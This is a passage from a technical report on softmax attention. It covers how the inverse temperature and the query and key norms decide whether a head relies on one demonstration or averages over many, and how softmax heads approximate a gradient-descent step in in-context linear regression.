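The required inverse temperature depends strongly on the dimension. Ten times as many keys require ten times the inverse temperature in three dimensions, but only 1.26 times in 21 dimensions. The relevant dimension is the local one near the query. If the keys lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the sphere, the dimension of that surface determines the exponent.

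### Equally correlated keys

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, analyse a different extreme, in which all the competitors have the same score. Each of $n$ unit vectors has an inner product of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other vector. When a vector attends to the whole set, its perfect match therefore leads each of the other $n-1$ vectors by $D = \beta(1-\rho)$, which is the worst case of the earlier guarantee. The match gets half the weight at $\beta = \ln(n-1)/(1-\rho)$, so the critical inverse temperature grows as $\log n$. If $\beta = \gamma \ln n$, the weight tends to 0 as $n$ grows when $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$ and to 1 when it is above. With $\rho = 0.5$ and 10,000 vectors, half the weight requires $\beta = 18.4$, and raising $\beta$ by a fifth increases the weight to 86 per cent.

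This perfectly symmetric arrangement needs at least as many dimensions as vectors. Chen and colleagues show that the $\log n$ law still holds if the inner products vary within a fixed range below 1. They also consider a prompt in which about $n^\tau$ of the vectors, with $\tau$ at most 1, are closer to the query than the rest. Under suitable conditions, for an intermediate range of $\beta$, attention ignores the rest and averages over the closer group instead of selecting one example.

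### Why the laws differ

The critical inverse temperature grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$, $\log n$ or a power of $n$, depending on the model. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) derive all such laws from one rule, which applies to any list of scores with a single highest score.

Take the scores before multiplication by $\beta$, and let $N(t)$ be the number of them within a distance $t$ of the top one, counting the top one itself. Measured against the top score's own term, these $N(t)$ scores add at least $N(t)e^{-\beta t}$ to the denominator. That amount is greater than 1 whenever $\beta$ is less than $\ln N(t)/t$. The scale that matters is the one set by the most competitive group:

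$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

Hayase and Karakida prove that if $\beta/\Lambda$ tends to 0 as the prompt grows, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes. If $\beta/\Lambda$ tends to infinity, the top score takes all the weight. Their proof needs no assumption that the scores are random. It also bounds the softmax denominator by $\beta/(\beta - \Lambda)$ when $\beta$ exceeds $\Lambda$, which gives a guarantee for a prompt of any length:

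$$a_{\max} \ge 1 - \frac{\Lambda}{\beta}.$$

In the worked example from the first section, the scores are 0.8, 0 and −1. The second score is 0.8 below the top, which gives $\ln 2/0.8 = 0.87$, and the third is 1.8 below, which gives $\ln 3/1.8 = 0.61$. $\Lambda$ is the larger of these, 0.87. The original scores correspond to $\beta = 1$, which is barely above $\Lambda$, and the top weight is 0.62. At $\beta = 5$ the bound gives a top weight of at least 0.83, and the actual weight is 0.98.

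| Scores before multiplication by $\beta$ | Distance between the top scores | Critical $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | About $1/\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
| One match and $n-1$ equal rivals | $1-\rho$ | $\ln n/(1-\rho)$ |
| Keys on a sphere of fixed dimension $d$ | Proportional to $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ | Proportional to $n^{2/(d-1)}$ |

The laws agree once we account for the gaps between the top scores. Gaussian scores have no upper limit, so the maximum keeps rising as the prompt grows, and the gaps just below it shrink slowly. On a sphere of fixed dimension, the score is bounded and a longer prompt includes more keys close to the query, so the gaps shrink quickly. For equally correlated keys, the gap stays the same, but all $n-1$ other keys sit at that distance from the top score, so $\beta$ must be large enough to offset their number. Chen and colleagues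 explain the difference between their $\log n$ law and the Gaussian $\sqrt{\log n}$ law in the same way.

### A sphere in many dimensions

Attention heads in language models often have keys with 64 or 128 components, and few prompts contain enough positions to cover a sphere of that dimension densely. The power law of Bruno and colleagues assumes that $n$ grows while $d$ stays fixed, so it may not describe such heads. The calculation in this subsection is this report's own and is heuristic, like the count of Gaussian scores above.

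On a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the inner product of a fixed direction with a random key has variance $1/d$. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) uses this to give the scores a standard deviation of $\beta/\sqrt d$. For large $d$ the inner products are approximately Gaussian, so we can set this standard deviation equal to the freezing threshold:

$$\frac{\beta_c}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt{2 \ln n}, \qquad \beta_c = \sqrt{2 d \ln n}.$$

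The Gaussian approximation could fail in the extreme tail, which is the part that matters here. To check it, we can repeat the count of scores with the exact shape of the distribution. The number of keys whose inner product with the query is near $u$ is roughly $n(1-u^2)^{d/2}$. The largest inner product $u_*$ is where this number falls to 1, so $u_*^2 = 1 - n^{-2/d}$. The crowd that dominates the denominator sits where $\beta u + \tfrac d2 \ln(1-u^2)$ is largest, and this requires $\beta = du/(1-u^2)$. Freezing begins when the crowd reaches $u_*$:

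$$\beta_c \approx \frac{d\,u_*}{1-u_*^2} = d\, n^{2/d}\sqrt{1 - n^{-2/d}} .$$

If $\ln n$ is much smaller than $d$, then $n^{2/d}$ is close to $1 + 2\ln n/d$ and the formula reduces to $\sqrt{2d\ln n}$. If $\ln n$ is much larger than $d$, the square root tends to 1 and $\beta_c$ grows as a power of $n$, with an exponent of $2/d$ in place of $2/(d-1)$ because the count is approximate. The square-root law and the power law are thus two ends of one curve. For $d = 64$ the curve gives these values:

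| Keys | $\sqrt{2d\ln n}$ | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | 42 | 58 |

The square-root law underestimates $\beta_c$ by 10 per cent at a hundred keys and by 28 per cent at a million. The pure power law predicts growth less accurately. It gives a rise in $\beta_c$ of a third between a hundred keys and a million, while the full formula gives more than a doubling.

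Two published results support this calculation. Derrida and Mottishaw's general rule for non-Gaussian energies places the transition at the slope of the log-density at the edge of the spectrum, and applying it to the sphere gives the same formula. Alemanno derives the freezing point for keys with $N$ binary components. If the keys are unrelated and rescaled to unit length, that threshold is also $\sqrt{2N \ln n}$.

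*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics* reports a transition at a lower inverse temperature, around $\sqrt d$, where the score scale is about 1 and the entropy of the attention weights has an inflection point. With 10,000 keys, freezing requires an inverse temperature about 4.3 times as high.

### Measurements in trained models

The scores in a trained transformer follow none of these distributions exactly, but $\Lambda$ can be computed for any row of attention scores. Hayase and Karakida computed it for two models. For each, they fitted an exponent $\xi$ such that $\Lambda$ grows with context length $n$ as $(\log n)^\xi$, and compared this growth with that of the inverse temperature that worked best.

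The first was Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens. They ran it on books and scientific papers at two and four times that length, multiplied the scores by $(\log n/\log 8192)^\xi$, and looked for the $\xi$ with the lowest prediction error. The second was a 124-million-parameter GPT model, which they trained from scratch with a separate learnable inverse temperature for each of its 1,024 positions.

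| Model and context length | Best or learned exponent | Exponent from the scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 to 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 to 1.76 |
| GPT, 124 million parameters, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The two columns agree on whether the exponent is above or below 1, the value that a $\log n$ law would require. Real attention scores therefore follow no single scaling law, but the scores can help identify which law applies. In Qwen, the competitors that determine $\Lambda$ lie very close to the top score, and the gap shrinks as the context grows.

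The exponents are less precise than they look, because $\log n$ hardly changes over these ranges. At 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 1 multiplies Qwen's scores by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 by 1.33. Each Qwen fit also uses only four context lengths. The experiments measured how well the models predict ordinary text, so they do not show how often one labelled example dominates a prediction. Hayase and Karakida also take the scores as given and do not explain how architecture and training produce them.

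### Longer prompts spread the weight

In all three score models, the critical scale rises with $n$, so adding demonstrations at a fixed score scale moves a head away from single-example dominance. This happens even in short prompts. The largest of ten independent standard Gaussian numbers exceeds the second largest by 0.54 on average, and this average gap shrinks to 0.36 for a hundred numbers. At a score scale of 4, the average gap between the top two scores therefore falls from 2.1 to 1.4. A top weight of 0.9 requires a gap of at least 2.2.

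This matters for Garg and colleagues' experiment, in which one trained model handles prompts of every length. Early in a prompt, a head with a fixed matrix $M$ could put most of its attention weight on a few examples, then average over many later in the same prompt.

If all scores lie within a range of fixed width $R$, attention must become less concentrated as $n$ grows, because no weight can exceed $e^R/n$, which tends to 0. Researchers call this dispersion, dilution or attention fading. *DashAttention* (2026) defines attention as dispersing if the entropy of its weights, divided by $\log n$ (the entropy of equal weights), tends to 1.

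Dispersion is a practical problem wherever a model has to find one item among many. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the reason retrieval fails when the prompt contains a very large collection of documents. *TabICLv2* (2026) addresses it in a model that predicts labels from the labelled rows of a table, the setting closest to in-context regression.

The usual remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with context length. Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) uses a multiple of $\log n$, as does Qwen beyond its training length. YaRN, a method for extending context windows, uses a factor that grows as $(\log n)^2$. With a factor of $\gamma \ln n$, a demonstration whose original score is $D$ higher than all the others gets $n^{\gamma D}$ times the weight of each. It keeps most of the weight in long prompts if $\gamma D$ is greater than 1.

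*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) compares fixed and length-dependent temperatures on a task with tables of cards, where larger tables have more competing pairs. The best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed from 48 cards on, and the best one for 32 cards failed from 256 on. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose gave correct answers at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

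A scaling factor that suits one kind of score can be wrong for another. Suppose the scores are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and the model multiplies them by $\ln n$. The score scale is then $\sqrt{\ln n/2}$ times the freezing threshold, a ratio that grows with $n$. According to the large-$n$ formula above, the share of prompts with a top weight over 0.9 rises from 10 per cent at a hundred demonstrations to 34 per cent at a million. For keys on a sphere of fixed dimension, the same factor grows too slowly to stop attention from dispersing.

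Sharper attention also does not help if the wrong item has the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* reports a case where reading only the top item gave the right answer for 36.3 per cent of sets of 4,096 items, because small errors in the scores changed which item came first. Another remedy is to apply the softmax only to the $k$ highest scores. *DashAttention* shows that the entropy of the attention weights then cannot exceed $\log k$, however long the context is. At most $k$ examples share the weight, but one dominates only if $k$ is 1 or its score is well above the others.

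### Related examples, changing queries and several heads

The Gaussian and spherical thresholds assume that no demonstration has a special relation to the query. A prompt that contains a near-copy of the query breaks this assumption. Suppose one demonstration has a score $L$ above the mean of the others, and the others are Gaussian with a standard deviation $s$ below the freezing threshold. Replacing their part of the denominator by its average, as Alemanno does for classes of stored patterns, gives the match a weight of about

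$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{\,s^2/2 - L}} .$$

A close match gets half the weight when its score lead is $L = \ln n + s^2/2$, where $n$ is the number of other demonstrations and $s$ is the score scale. At $s = 1$, the required lead is 5.1 for a hundred other demonstrations and 9.7 for ten thousand. One close match can dominate even when random scores of the same scale would be far from freezing, but a longer prompt makes this harder because the required lead grows with $\ln n$.

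Dependence between the keys can make it more or less likely that one example dominates. A component shared by all the scores cancels in the softmax, so only the spread left after subtracting it affects the weights. Clusters of similar keys produce near-ties at the top and make dominance less likely, as in Alemanno's experiments with clothing pictures. Milder dependence may change little. Bruno and colleagues argue that their exponent still holds when keys are weakly correlated, provided that close matches to the query are not clustered.

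The calculations also hold the query fixed. In the regression head, $s$ is the length of $Mx$, so two queries can give different score scales with the same demonstrations, and the head may freeze for one query and average for the other. Each threshold also applies to only one head. In a layer with several heads, a demonstration that wins in one may not dominate the layer's prediction.

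## How norms set the score scale and choose the winner

A score is a dot product, so it depends on the lengths of both vectors as well as on the angle between them. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the query vector $q$ and the key $k_i$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert \cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao et al., 2026) distinguishes the effects of the query's length and a key's length. The query's length multiplies all the scores in a prediction, so it acts as an inverse temperature. A key's length multiplies only that key's scores, so it can change which demonstration scores highest.

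### Three sources of the score scale

In the single regression head, where $s_i = x_i^\top M x$, the difference between two scores is

$$s_i - s_j = (x_i - x_j)^\top M x .$$

Multiplying the query by $c$ multiplies every score difference by $c$, including the score gap. Multiplying all the inputs by $c$, including the query, multiplies the differences by $c^2$. Multiplying $M$ by $c$ also multiplies the differences by $c$. Since $M$ is the product of the key and query matrices, doubling both matrices quadruples the differences.

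Bruno and colleagues combine these influences in one number. With key matrix $K$ and query matrix $Q$, a head with inverse temperature $\beta$ behaves exactly like one with a query of length 1 and inverse temperature $\beta\lVert K^\top Q x\rVert$. Two queries of equal length can therefore produce attention of different sharpness if the matrices stretch one direction more than another.

Multiplying all the inputs by $c$ multiplies the score scale by $c^2$, so a change of units can turn an averaging head into one that relies on a few examples. Suppose a prompt has a hundred demonstrations with Gaussian inputs and a score scale of 1.5, half the freezing threshold. Doubling all the inputs raises the score scale to 6, twice the threshold. Least squares gives each label the same coefficient before and after, because the factors of $c$ in $x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ cancel.

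### Distance and length in one score

With the identity for $M$, we can rewrite the dot product as

$$q \cdot k_i = -\tfrac12\lVert q-k_i\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert k_i\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert q\rVert^2 .$$

The last term cancels in the softmax. If the keys have equal length, the middle term cancels too, leaving the Gaussian kernel smoother described earlier, which becomes the nearest neighbour in the sharp limit. Otherwise, each demonstration's kernel weight is multiplied by $e^{\lVert k_i\rVert^2/2}$, which does not depend on the query.

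This factor can outweigh a perfect match. Let the query be $(2,0)$, with demonstration A at $(2,0)$ and demonstration B at $(4,3)$.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Minus half the squared distance | 0 | −6.5 |
| Half the squared key norm | 2 | 12.5 |
| Half the squared query norm | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 4 | 8 |
| Attention weight | 0.018 | 0.982 |

B receives 98 per cent of the weight, although A is identical to the query. B's extra length has the same effect as including 36,000 copies of B in a true kernel smoother. With the earlier function $f(u,v) = 10u + 5v$, the labels of A and B are 20 and 55, and the head predicts 54.4 instead of the correct answer, 20.

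Sharper attention makes this worse. Doubling the query widens the gap in B's favour from 4 to 8, and doubling all three inputs widens it to 16. Halving all three reduces the gap to 1, but B still has 73 per cent of the weight.

We can solve the problem by appending an extra coordinate, $-\tfrac12\lVert k_i\rVert^2$ for each key and 1 for the query. The scores become 2 for A and −4.5 for B, and A gets 99.8 per cent of the weight. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, prove a more general version. They add all squares and pairwise products of the input's components to the embedding, and one softmax head then reproduces a Gaussian kernel smoother exactly, even when a matrix weights the squared distance. Neither construction shows that training would find such an embedding.

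### Which demonstrations can win

For a given query $x$, the demonstration that extends farthest in the direction of $Mx$ gets the highest score. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* that a key strictly inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them) cannot have the highest score for any query. A demonstration in the middle of the inputs may therefore never dominate, however closely it matches the query.

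The problem is worst when inputs are single numbers. The scores are then proportional to $x_i$, so either the largest or the smallest input in the prompt wins. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the query is 1, and one demonstration also has input 1. Any other demonstration scores higher than this one if its input exceeds 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With 40 other demonstrations, the one that matches the query wins in about one prompt in a thousand.

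In 20 dimensions, the setting used by Garg and colleagues, a typical input has length 4.5. A random demonstration then scores higher than an exact copy of the query only about four times in a million, because random inputs in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to the query. This depends on the inputs having similar lengths. If a prompt mixes short and very long inputs, a long input can score higher than a close match.

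Keys in trained language models differ in length, though seldom extremely. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) examined 5,888 heads in 16 models and found that in 99.8 per cent of the heads, the largest squared key norm was at most five times the average. A ratio below five can still produce the longest-example effect, as in the example above, where B's squared norm is only 1.7 times the average of the two.

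### What normalisation removes

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a vector's components from each component, then divides by their standard deviation. Before any learned adjustment, the resulting vector has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of components. Most current transformers apply LayerNorm, or a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, just before attention.

Brody and colleagues tested the effect on small four-layer language models with eight-component vectors. Between 32 and 51 per cent of the keys in each layer could never have the highest score without the rescaling to equal length, and rescaling reduced this to zero. They expect less benefit in large models, where a vector rarely falls inside the convex hull of the others.

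LayerNorm gives the vectors that enter the head equal length, but the key matrix can still produce keys of different lengths. This does not make the longest input win again, because the key matrix can be moved to the query's side, as Bruno and colleagues do. The scores are then dot products between one transformed query and vectors of equal length, so the winner is the transformed query's nearest neighbour, which may not be the original query's. LayerNorm also doesn't fix the overall scale of the scores, because training can enlarge both the query and key matrices.

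When one vector holds both an input and its label, LayerNorm fixes only their combined length. A large label then shrinks the input part, so the scores depend on the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues use such joint vectors, and adding LayerNorm before linear attention made their model less accurate than gradient descent and less similar to it. The labels' effect on the scores may be part of the reason.

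Query-key normalisation (QK-Norm) acts later, on the query and key vectors. It usually includes a learned multiplier, or gain, for each component, shared across all positions. Without gains, each vector has length $\sqrt{d_k}$ and no score can exceed $\sqrt{d_k}$, or 8 for a head with 64 components. By the earlier formula for a close match, a perfectly aligned key would then get about 95 per cent of the weight among a hundred random keys but only 15 per cent among ten thousand. Gains, or a factor that grows with context length, can concentrate the weight on that key again.

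| Normalisation | Can length decide the winner? | Does the query's length affect sharpness? | Upper limit on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | None |
| LayerNorm before attention | Not the length of the input | No | Depends on key and query matrices |
| Keys only | No | Yes | Depends on the query's length |
| Queries and keys, with gains | Only through the gains | No | Depends on the gains |
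| Queries and keys, without gains | No | No | $\sqrt{d_k}$ |

Key length also carries information that models use. In language models with 190 million parameters, Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between texts but kept the key directions unchanged. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with QK-Norm. They propose encoding length as a pattern of sines and cosines with a fixed norm. At 7 billion parameters, this gave a validation loss of 2.86, compared with 2.89 for standard attention and 2.90 for QK-Norm.

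*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) recommends normalising only the keys as a compromise. This removes the advantage of long keys, while each query's norm still controls how sharp its attention is.

### Single numbers after normalisation

Normalisation can erase the size of an input when each input is one number, as in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024). A model turns the number $x$ into a vector, typically $xu + b$ with learned vectors $u$ and $b$. If $b$ is zero, these vectors all lie on one line, and rescaling them to a fixed length preserves only the sign of $x$. The numbers 1, 2 and 50 then have identical keys, so the head gives them equal scores.

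If $b$ is non-zero, the normalised vector preserves some of the magnitude of $x$ as an angle. Suppose $u$ and $b$ are perpendicular, have equal length and each have components that average to zero. The normalised vector for $x$ then makes an angle of $\arctan x$ with $b$. This angle grows from 45 to 63 degrees between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, but only from 84 to 87 degrees between $x = 10$ and $x = 20$.

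With the identity for $M$, the demonstration closest in angle to the query scores highest, so an input in the middle can now win. But the angles between large inputs are small, so their scores are close. For a query at 10, the score gap between demonstrations at 10 and 20 is about 40 times smaller than the gap between demonstrations at 1 and 2 for a query at 1. A head sharp enough to pick one example among small inputs may therefore average over large ones. Without normalisation, larger inputs widen the gaps instead. In a real model, position codes and label components also contribute to $b$, so the exact angles will differ.

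### Growth of the scores during training

Query and key vectors often grow longer during training, and growth in one can drive growth in the other. The derivative of $q \cdot k$ with respect to $q$ is $k$, so longer keys cause larger updates to the query, and longer queries cause larger updates to the keys. Govindarajan and colleagues add that each key's gradient is weighted by its attention weight. Keys with little weight contribute little to learning, so a key that wins early is hard to displace.

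In one retrieval task, the vector holding the answer came from a different distribution than the rest. In about half the training samples, a fixed marker also identified the answer. In failed runs with standard attention, the norms of the marked answers' keys kept growing, and the model learned only the marker. Normalising only the keys led to the correct solution in 58 per cent of runs across the training settings tested. Normalising both queries and keys almost never did, because the answer vector's length was part of the signal.

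In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team trained a 53-billion-parameter test model with Muon, a recent method for updating weights, and the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026), the largest score in a GPT-2 model without LayerNorm grew from 40,000 to 6.2 billion within about 30 training steps, and the model then failed numerically.

Large scores are a concern partly because they can cause attention-entropy collapse, in which a head puts almost all its weight on one or a few positions. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that the earlier formula for the lead that guarantees a given weight also gives the minimum range of scores needed for that weight. For one of 10,001 keys to hold 90 per cent of the weight, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least 11.4. A wide range does not guarantee such concentration. In one head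 described in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), the largest score rose from 2 to 209 over 60,000 steps and to 1,144 by step 70,000, but the top attention weight was then only 0.33 because several scores were nearly equal. By step 86,000 the top weight had reached 0.85.

### How large models limit the scores

*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) surveys the remedies, some of which normalise the query and key vectors, while others cap the scores or restrain the weight matrices. Kimi K2 restrains the weight matrices with QK-Clip. After each update, QK-Clip compares every head's largest score $S_{\max}$ with a threshold $\tau$. If $S_{\max}$ exceeds $\tau$, QK-Clip in its basic form multiplies the head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt{\tau/S_{\max}}$ each. With $\tau = 100$ and $S_{\max} = 400$, both matrices shrink by half.

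In the full Kimi K2 run, on 15.5 trillion tokens, the largest score rose quickly to the cap of 100 and stayed there for about 30 per cent of training. It then fell to a lower, stable range without any change to $\tau$. A cap of 100 prevents numerical failure, but it allows far more than the 11.4 above, so a head can still rely on one position.

Reducing the scores at their source appears to matter. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compares emergency measures applied at the same step of a failing low-precision training run. Clipping on the query-key side restored healthy training in both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Adjusting the maximum inside the softmax did not restore it, and the losses ended at 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the scores also worked, provided the cap's derivative reduced the gradients that reach the query vectors and keys.

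QK-Norm does not always stop scores from growing, because its learned gains can grow instead. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score rose slowly and then levelled off. In *DriveZero* (2026), the largest dot product in a vision model for driving still reached 5,125 with QK-Norm, compared with 995 under QK-Clip with a threshold of 1,000. Scores can also grow when a single normalisation covers a whole layer, because it limits the heads' combined size but not each head's share. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a few heads with runaway scores under this scheme. Normalising each head separately suppressed them.

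*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a model that predicts the labels of table rows from labelled rows in its context. QK-Norm's gains and a separate learned query scale kept growing in the first layer that compares rows, while the training loss barely changed. In the regression version, that layer's mean learned temperature coefficient grew about 30 times as large in one 16-bit number format as in another, and predictions got worse.

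Qu and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. Averaging many value vectors partly cancels them out. For a hundred unrelated vectors of equal length, the average is only about a tenth as long as each one. A head that concentrates on a few rows therefore adds a larger vector to the network's running state, and if this lowers the loss, training pushes the scores higher still. Normalising the head's output stabilised development runs but reduced accuracy. The released model instead drops the gains and gives each head one learned coefficient, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of rows. Training pulls the coefficient towards zero, but heads can still concentrate on a few labelled rows when that improves the prediction.

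## When the same attention head computes a regression

An attention head that copies one label when its score scale is large can perform something close to a step of gradient descent when the scale is small. The implicit-regression hypothesis grew out of this connection between attention and gradient descent, which is exact for attention without a softmax and approximate for ordinary attention.

### Gradient descent in a linear attention layer

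In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each demonstration occupies one vector $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query occupies $(x, 0)$. The key and query matrices keep only the inputs, so the score is $x_i \cdot x$, and the value matrix keeps only the label. Linear attention multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results. With a factor of $\eta/n$, and a change of sign at the output, the total is

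$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i .$$

This is the first section's formula for one gradient step on the squared error. At $w = 0$ the gradient of the loss is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and $w_1 \cdot x$ is the sum above.

The layer also changes the demonstrations. It replaces each label $y_i$ with the residual $y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i$, the part that the new coefficients leave unexplained. For any further change $v$ in the coefficients,

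$$(w_1 + v)\cdot x_i - y_i = v \cdot x_i - (y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i),$$

so a second gradient step on the original labels is the same as a first step on the residuals. A stack of such layers therefore performs several steps, although no layer stores the coefficients themselves. In the worked example from the first section, with $\eta = 1$, the prediction is 6.27 after one layer, 8.49 after two and 9.32 after three. The correct label is 10.

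To find out whether training leads to this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten demonstrations in ten dimensions. Its loss equaled that of one gradient step with the best fixed learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices also matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. When the test inputs covered up to twice the training range, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew together.

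Matching deeper models required a modified algorithm. A trained two-layer model was more accurate than two steps of plain gradient descent, but it matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, so that directions with a large spread no longer slow down the fit. For a model with five separate layers, the variant needed ten tuned parameters to match the predictions, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss. The evidence for the five-layer model is therefore mostly about its predictions, whereas the evidence for the one-layer model also covers its weights.

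Von Oswald and colleagues based their version of the implicit-regression hypothesis on these results. They expected their linear models to explain only part of the process. A later section covers whether the hypothesis describes language models.

### Why one linear layer learns this step

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) proves that every linear attention layer that minimises the expected squared error makes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. The proof assumes standard Gaussian inputs, a standard Gaussian coefficient vector for each prompt, and label noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

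The best predictor in this setting is ridge regression, which requires the inverse of $X^\top X + \sigma^2 I$. A single linear layer can't compute an inverse, because it only adds up products of inputs and labels. The proof compares two targets for the layer's coefficients, the ridge solution and a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$. Labels are as likely to be positive as negative, so terms with an odd power of the labels average to zero. The remaining terms are the same for both targets, up to a constant that the layer can't affect. The layer can match the second target exactly, so doing so is optimal.

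The formula for the best learning rate contains two expectations. For Gaussian data they work out to

$$\eta = \frac{n}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2}.$$

Without noise, the single gradient step then leaves a share $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the label variance unexplained. With 20 dimensions, this share is 34 per cent for 40 demonstrations and 17 per cent for 100, while least squares makes no error in either case. Garg and colleagues' transformer was far more accurate than the single step with 40 demonstrations, so it must do much more than one gradient step.

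If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimum is a preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix to correct for the covariance of the inputs. Changing the labels has less effect, and Mahankali and colleagues show that the same linear step remains optimal when a random neural network generates them. They attribute this to the architecture, which cannot use more complex structure in the labels. A gradient step in a trained linear layer is therefore weak evidence about what a richer model would learn from the same data.

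### Softmax attention with small scores

A softmax head comes close to the linear one when all its scores are small. Replacing $e^{s_i}$ with $1 + s_i$ and keeping first-order terms gives

$$a_i \approx \frac1n\,(1 + s_i - \bar s), \qquad \hat y \approx \bar y + \frac1n\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, y_i ,$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar y$ are the average score and the average label. With scores $s_i = g\,x_i\cdot x$, the sum is a gradient step with learning rate $g$, on inputs from which the head has subtracted their mean. The other term, $\bar y$, does not depend on the query at all.

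This constant term is a problem because $g$ has to be small. To get a learning rate of 1 at $g = 0.01$, the model must multiply the head's output by 100, which also multiplies $\bar y$ by 100. With a hundred demonstrations, the average label is typically about a tenth of a label's standard deviation from zero, so the multiplied term is about ten times as large as a typical label.

A second head with scores $-g\,x_i\cdot x$ solves the problem. Its output contains the same average label, but the gradient step has the opposite sign. Subtracting the two outputs and multiplying by $\mu$ gives

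$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu g}{n}\sum_i \big((x_i - \bar x)\cdot x\big)\, y_i ,$$

a gradient step with learning rate $2\mu g$. The second-order terms cancel as well, because they have the same sign in both heads.

In the worked example, with $g = 0.1$, the positive head returns 2.63 and the negative head 1.35, both close to the average label of 2. Five times their difference is 6.39, compared with 6.40 from the exact gradient step on centred inputs. The demonstration that points away from the query now has a negative coefficient, −0.31.

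Trained models use this arrangement. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, one softmax head could not match a gradient step, but adding a second head removed most of the difference. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer softmax models on prompts with 40 demonstrations in five dimensions and a noise variance of 0.1, then examined the learned weights. In every trained head, the score had the form $g\,x_i \cdot x$, and the output was $\mu$ times the weighted average of the labels.

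| Trained model | $g$ | $\mu$ | Typical score scale, $g\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 | 0.29 |

The two-head model has a learning rate of about 0.89, close to the best value of 0.88 predicted by He and colleagues' theory. A four-head model learned the same predictor. One positive head supplied half of it, two negative heads together supplied the other half, and the fourth head contributed nothing.

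He et al. also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions, such as $1 + \tanh(s)$. The trained models again had a positive and a negative head, with learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. The regression therefore depends on the first-order term these functions share, not on the exponential's ability to single out one example.

### Why one head keeps larger scores than two

The single head's larger scores are the result of a compromise. In He and colleagues' approximation to the loss, the useful part of the prediction grows with $\mu g$, and the random error is

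$$\mu^2 (1+\sigma^2)\,\frac{e^{d g^2}}{n}.$$

A typical query has length $\sqrt d$, so the score scale is $s = g\sqrt d$ and the fraction $e^{dg^2}/n$ equals $1/(n e^{-s^2})$. The denominator, $n e^{-s^2}$, is the effective number of examples for a head well below the freezing threshold. The formula therefore describes the error of an average over that many labels, magnified by the output multiplier.

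If $\mu g$ stays fixed, the error is proportional to $e^{s^2}/s^2$, which is smallest at $s = 1$. Larger scores reduce the effective number of examples, while smaller scores require a larger multiplier, which magnifies the average label.

With a positive and a negative head, the average label cancels and the error is proportional to $\sinh(s^2)/s^2$. This error keeps falling as $s$ approaches zero, where it is smaller than the single head's minimum by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. For the experiment above, the approximation predicts an error, excluding label noise, of 0.27 with one head and 0.12 with two, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. The loss is nearly flat at small scores, so training ends at a small positive $g$ rather than at zero.

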